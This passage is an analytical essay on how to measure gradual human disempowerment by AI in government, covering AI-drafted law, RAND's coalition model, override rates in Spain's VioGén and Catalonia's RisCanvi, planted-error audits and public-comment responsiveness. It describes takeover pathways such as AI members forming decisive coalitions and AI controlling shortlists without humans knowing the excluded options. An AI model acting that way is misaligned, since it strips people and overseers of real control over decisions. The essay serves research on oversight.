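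For gradual disempowerment, it matters whether AI drafted a text or only edited it. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared human texts with AI-generated and AI-edited ones. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary and a more even spread of word frequencies than human text. Measures of style could distinguish edited text from generated text, but had more trouble distinguishing it from human writing. Neural detectors were better at identifying AI editing, and combining the two methods worked better still. A detector that separates drafting from editing therefore seems possible, but the paper tested encyclopedia articles, how-to guides, Reddit posts and scientific abstracts, so someone would need to repeat the work on official documents.

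Even a perfect detector of AI drafting would measure only who chose the words. In the earlier example of the noise regulation for night-time deliveries, one official might read the residents' objections, settle on 60 decibels and ask a chatbot to tidy her prose. Another might ask the chatbot what the limit should be, accept its answer and write the regulation himself. A detector may well flag the first regulation but would find no AI wording in the second, even though AI made the decision only in the second case. It would also miss any advice that a minister takes from AI and puts into his own words.

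### Is the law becoming harder to understand?

Kulveit and his co-authors also wanted someone to track whether laws are becoming too complex to read without AI. Researchers have measured the complexity of laws for years, mostly by counting words, counting cross-references (places where one section refers to another), and estimating readability from features such as sentence length and rare words.

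Law was growing quickly long before chatbots. Katz, Coupette and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law*, counted federal statutes in the United States and Germany. Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Law Over Time*, added regulations:

| | Period | Words | Growth in words | Growth in cross-references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US statutes | 1994–2018 | 14.0 to 21.2 million | 51% | 53% |
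| German statutes | 1994–2018 | 4.5 to 7.4 million | 64% | 81% |
| US regulations | 1998–2019 | 43.9 to 84.3 million | 92% | 159% |

Katz and colleagues attribute the growth in statutes mainly to the expansion of the welfare state and the taxes that pay for it. Jeong, Holehouse and colleagues (2025), in *A Century of Evolution*, extend the American record back to 1926 and forward to 2023. They find that the law grew steadily throughout and that links between its different areas became denser.

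These counts are imperfect guides to how hard the law is to use. Coupette and colleagues note that new references tend to point to sections that are already prominent, so the difficulty of navigating the law grows more slowly than the number of references suggests. Jeong and colleagues also found that word frequencies in the law have become less equal over time, which they interpret as a sign of standardisation. More uniform wording could make a longer code easier to follow.

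Readability formulas need checking against human judgement. Alschner's *Validating Readability and Complexity Metrics* collects laws from five common-law jurisdictions, each in its original version and in a plain-language version rewritten by experts. A formula is of little use if it gives both versions similar scores. Researchers can also use language models to rate complexity. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) cites research by Bussing and colleagues in which the models' ratings of bills' complexity correlated meaningfully with experts' ratings.

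None of the three long-run series goes past 2023, so they provide a baseline but no evidence about AI. An increase over the next few years may just continue the old trend, since American regulations already grew by about 3% a year between 1998 and 2019. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to compare similar offices that adopted AI drafting at different times. If one ministry's regulations grew by 8% after it adopted AI, while those of a comparable ministry without AI grew by 5%, AI might explain the extra three percentage points. This assumes that both had been growing at the same rate before and that no other change affected only one of them.

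AI could also make the law easier to read. Drafters could use it to find contradictions, shorten sentences or remove unnecessary cross-references. But it also makes extra text very easy to produce. There is little direct evidence either way, and different measures could give conflicting results for the same text. When Karr and colleagues ran their abstracts through the humanizer, the text became more complex by length, rising from an average of 180 to 229 words, but simpler by vocabulary, with the share of long words falling from 18% to 14%.

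Testing readers would be more direct. Researchers could give people a section of law and ask what it requires of them, letting only half of them use AI. If those with AI did well and those without it did badly, people would be depending on AI to understand the law. Repeating the test every few years would show whether that dependence was growing, which word counts cannot show.

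## Who decides, and whether citizens' preferences still count

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, is the most systematic attempt to measure who decides. It builds on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision.

### Counting coalitions

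A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to fix the outcome. It is minimal if it loses that power when any member leaves. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, meaning which groups can fix an outcome
- the size of the minimal coalitions
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, including how many of their members are human

In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can carry a vote. Three members can be chosen from five in ten ways, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens to these coalitions as AI systems take over seats.

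| AI members | All human | Two humans, one AI | One human, two AIs | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

When two of the five members are AIs, the three humans can decide alone if they all agree, while the AIs need at least one human. If a third AI replaces a human, the AIs can decide alone and the humans can't. Both cases have ten minimal coalitions of three, so the change is visible only in who belongs to them.

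Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway AI enfranchisement. In human disenfranchisement, people drop out of the decision and are not replaced. If two of five human members leave, any two of the remaining three can decide. The minimal coalitions are still entirely human, but they have shrunk from three members to two.

The table may understate the AIs' power because it treats them as independent voters. Suppose the two AI members are copies of one model and always vote alike. The three humans can vote yes or no in eight ways, and the AI pair determines the result in six of them. Each human determines the result in only two of the eight ways the other two humans and the AI pair can vote.

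In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices, and nobody outside it has any say. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains why people might not recover from this. The AIs would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI systems from so many institutions would be costly.

Taken literally, the formal condition also covers cases that have nothing to do with AI. A five-person committee that must decide unanimously has only one minimal coalition, the whole committee. A junta of three generals could qualify too. The end state is therefore a warning about AI only if people are missing from the coalition.

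### Who makes the shortlist

The third pathway is agenda control, or power over which options reach the people who decide. Suppose a committee of five people must choose one of twelve sites for a freight depot, and an AI system first cuts the list to three. The committee still has the same ten minimal coalitions as before, all of them human, but none can choose any of the nine sites the AI removed. Counting the sites that some group of members could secure would show a fall from twelve to three.

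Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest of the three pathways because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded. Members might have the right to reopen the list of options, but they would need to know what was missing.

Researchers could test whether an AI's shortlist affects decisions by giving a second committee the full list of options in a random sample of cases. If the second committee often chose an option that the AI had excluded, the shortlist was probably affecting outcomes. Researchers would need to run the same test on shortlists made by civil servants, who have always had agenda control too. Otherwise, they might blame AI for taking power that ministers had already given up to civil servants.

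### What override rates show

In most offices, AI systems recommend decisions but don't vote on them. An official accepts, changes or rejects each recommendation. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often officials change or reject recommendations (the override rate), how much time they have for each decision, and the range of tasks that AI handles.

Spain has one of the few public systems with a published override rate. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, police complete a 35-item form in VioGén, a statistical tool that rates her risk of further violence. The rating determines how much protection she gets. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers keep the rating in 95% of cases, an override rate of about 5%. That figure comes from a 2014 study, although Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, attributes it to the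 audit. Officials gave about the same figure a decade later, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

According to Eticas, officers could raise a rating but not lower it. In RAND's terms, an officer was decisive in giving a woman more protection, but the software could block any reduction. The 5% therefore excludes every case in which an officer thought the rating was too high.

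A low override rate may mean that the advice is good. Spain's Interior Ministry credits VioGén with helping to reduce violence, and according to government figures, repeat attacks have fallen from 40% to about 15% of cases since 2007. Other changes in policing could explain some of that fall, and Juanjo Medina, a researcher at the University of Seville, told The New York Times that the system's effectiveness remains unclear.

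The newspaper also examined judicial reports on 98 women killed by partners or former partners after a VioGén assessment. VioGén had rated 55 of them, or 56%, as at negligible or low risk. By comparison, 83% of all active cases had those ratings in 2024. If the proportion was similar in earlier years, women with those ratings were less likely to be killed than women with higher ones, even though women with higher ratings received more protection. The ratings therefore probably contain useful information, but VioGén still rated many women in mortal danger as at negligible or low risk.

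There are also signs that officers rubber-stamp the ratings. Eticas cites a report that officers relied more on the automatic rating when the pandemic increased their workload. A police union told The New York Times that in some places one officer handles more than 100 victims. Spain reformed the system in 2025, and Sanz Gallardo reports that the new version, VioGén 2, drops the "no risk" category and requires police to collect more information about a victim's circumstances. No override rate for VioGén 2 appears to be public.

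Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi, another statistical tool, to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. About 100 validators check whether its rating fits the information that other staff have entered. In a spoken estimate, an official in the Catalan justice department told AlgorithmWatch that the rating matches the validators' decision "in 95% of cases, if not more" (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*).

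Agreement between staff and the algorithm may hide a good deal of human judgement. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) reports on focus groups that included professionals from the Catalan justice department. Some said that staff "compensate" for a high value on one risk factor with a lower value on another, so that the final rating is the one they think appropriate. Such a case would count as agreement with the algorithm even though a person had chosen the result.

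The same researchers ran an experiment with a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Participants read about people leaving prison and estimated each person's risk of returning within two years. Most then saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. The experts in criminology and social work revised 37% of their estimates, compared with 13% for data scientists and about 26% for people recruited online. Revisions generally moved participants' estimates closer to the algorithm's, so these percentages are not override rates.

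Revisions generally improved accuracy, but most of the gains over control groups without algorithmic help were not statistically significant. The professional and student groups had only 68 members in total. Castillo Ocaranza, a co-author, says their research found the Catalan tool about as accurate as human experts. That makes it more plausible that validators usually agree with it for good reasons.

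Offices could learn more by recording an official's judgement before showing them the AI's recommendation. Ujué Agudo, who studies how AI influences human decisions, suggested this order to The New York Times. Suppose one official initially disagrees with the AI in 20 of 100 cases but then follows its recommendation in 15 of them. Another disagrees in five and overrides the AI in all five. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the AI changed 15 of the first official's decisions and none of the second's. A weakness of this method is that people who expected algorithmic help in the Catalan experiment made less accurate first estimates than the control group, possibly because they put less effort into them.

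*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes random audits to find officials who approve recommendations too quickly to have checked them. An official who approves 120 files in an hour spends an average of 30 seconds on each, which is hardly enough to read a long file. A long decision time proves much less, because a slower official may still not be thinking about the case.

### Planting errors

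*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending overseers examples they should flag and seeing whether they do. To see why this helps, let *e* be the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong recommendations that officials override, and *u* the share of correct ones that they override. The override rate *o* is then:

*o* = *c* × *e* + *u* × (1 − *e*)

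| | Careful office | Rubber-stamping office |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommendations that are wrong (*e*) | 5% | 20% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden (*c*) | 90% | 15% |
| Correct recommendations overridden (*u*) | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Override rate (*o*) | 5% | 5% |

Both of these hypothetical offices have an override rate of about 5%. If auditors planted 50 errors in each, staff would probably catch about 45 in the careful office and seven or eight in the other. That is enough to tell the offices apart, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many errors each one catches. If staff caught 45 of the 50, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 97%.

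The planted errors need to resemble real ones, and staff who know about the test may become more careful. Auditors also can't give a woman in danger a falsely low rating and wait to see what happens. They would have to use old or invented cases, or correct the error before anyone acted on it.

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced something close to this test. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a tool that scores the risk to the children from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases require an investigation unless a supervisor agrees otherwise. For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so staff saw incorrect scores.

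*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Because these were real decisions, this is strong evidence that officials don't always rubber-stamp recommendations. But many of the errors were small, and staff could check the score against the call itself and the family's records. An official who sees only the AI's summary of a case is much less likely to notice a mistake.

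Training may matter as well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds that cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, are less prone than members of the public to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. A catch rate measured in one office may therefore not hold in another.

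A reply to the LessWrong post objects that planted errors mostly test for failures that auditors already expect, and that they miss institutional reasons for failure. Staff may recognise an error but do nothing for fear of liability, or may report it to an organisation that responds too slowly.

The case of Stefany González Escarraman, reported by The New York Times, shows how a second check can fail. In 2016 VioGén rated her risk as negligible after her husband had punched and choked her. A judge could still have granted a restraining order but refused, citing the rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. An audit that counted only the police officer's response to the rating would miss the judge's reliance on it. A better audit would follow each planted error through every later stage and record whether anyone changed the outcome and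 how long it took.

### Estimating responsiveness

Human officials could control every decision in a ministry and still ignore the public. A single decision can't show how responsive a government is, so political scientists check across many decisions whether popular proposals become policy more often than unpopular ones.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made the best-known estimate in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular policy change. They then checked whether the government made each change within four years. For every proposal they estimated support among people with middle incomes (*C*) and among people at the 90th percentile of income (*E*), whom they used to represent economic elites. They also built an index of the positions of major interest groups (*G*). Their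 regression has this form, where *Y* is 1 if the government adopted the change and 0 if it didn't:

*Y* = *a* + *b*₁*C* + *b*₂*E* + *b*₃*G* + error

Each *b* is the increase in the predicted chance of adoption from a measure's lowest value to its highest, with the other two measures held constant.

| | Considered alone | With the others held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
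| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Popular policies were adopted more often, but average citizens' support made almost no difference once Gilens and Page accounted for the other two groups. They concluded that average citizens often got what they wanted only because wealthier people wanted it too.

Critics doubt that the regression can separate the groups' influence so clearly. The preferences of average citizens and elites were correlated at 0.78, and the full model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) used simulations to show that the method tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens by a wide margin. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the rich and the middle class disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The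 rich got their way on 53% of those and the middle class on 47%.

The criticisms make 0.03 a poor estimate of citizens' influence, but they don't show that the true figure is high. Winning nearly half of the disagreements could also be partly luck, since most proposals fail whoever supports them. This uncertainty strengthens the earlier objection that citizens may have had little influence to lose.

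Researchers could test whether AI makes agencies less responsive to citizens' preferences by comparing agencies that adopted it with similar ones that didn't, before and after adoption. They would need to know when each agency adopted AI and for which decisions, and have public opinion data on those decisions.

This comparison would require a lot of data. Suppose a third of proposals succeed and public support for them has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Suppose also that AI halves responsiveness, so that the gap in success rates between proposals everyone wants and proposals nobody wants falls from 60 points to 30. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly 1,900 decisions from each group in each period, or about 7,700 in total. That is more than four times as many as Gilens and Page collected. Most agency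 decisions are also too obscure for pollsters to ask about. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

### Public comments

Researchers can also study responsiveness through comments on proposed regulations, which cover decisions that polls don't cover. US agencies must generally publish proposed rules, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. Researchers can record what each commenter asked for and check whether the final rule moved in that direction.

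Jason and Susan Webb Yackee studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). They found that business commenters influenced the final rules and other commenters did not. So comments can change rules, but a large number of comments from citizens doesn't show that they have much influence. As with opinion polls, the outcome may also match what people wanted by coincidence.

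If officials read only an AI summary of public comments, the system that writes it has some control over the agenda, because it affects which objections they consider. In May 2025 the British government announced that its AI tool Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, with results almost identical to those of officials. Experts in the Scottish government checked and refined the themes. This is encouraging evidence that AI can count common opinions, but a rule may need to change because of a single comment, which a summary of common opinions could leave out.

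In the earlier example of night-time deliveries, suppose one of the 3,000 responses comes from a hospital that could not receive oxygen under the new noise limit. A summary of the main themes could accurately report that most residents want less noise and still leave out the hospital. Researchers could test for this with old consultations in which particular comments led officials to change a rule. They would run the AI system on all the responses and check whether those comments appeared prominently enough for an official to notice them.

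AI can also write the comments. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, submitted 1,001 computer-generated comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments the federal government received, and people he later tested did no better than chance at telling them from human comments. Weiss told the government what he had done and withdrew the comments.

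People can also fake public opinion without a language model. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people who had not consented. One college student used software to submit another 7.7 million under invented names.

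AI also helps people who have something to say but struggle to write it down. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) similarly argues that AI makes it easier to draft proposals and mobilise supporters for citizen-initiated referendums, but may weaken public deliberation and trust. An AI-text detector can't distinguish a real complaint that a resident wrote with a chatbot from one that a company submitted under an invented resident's name. Agencies could learn more by contacting a random sample of the named commenters and asking whether they sent the comment and agree with it.
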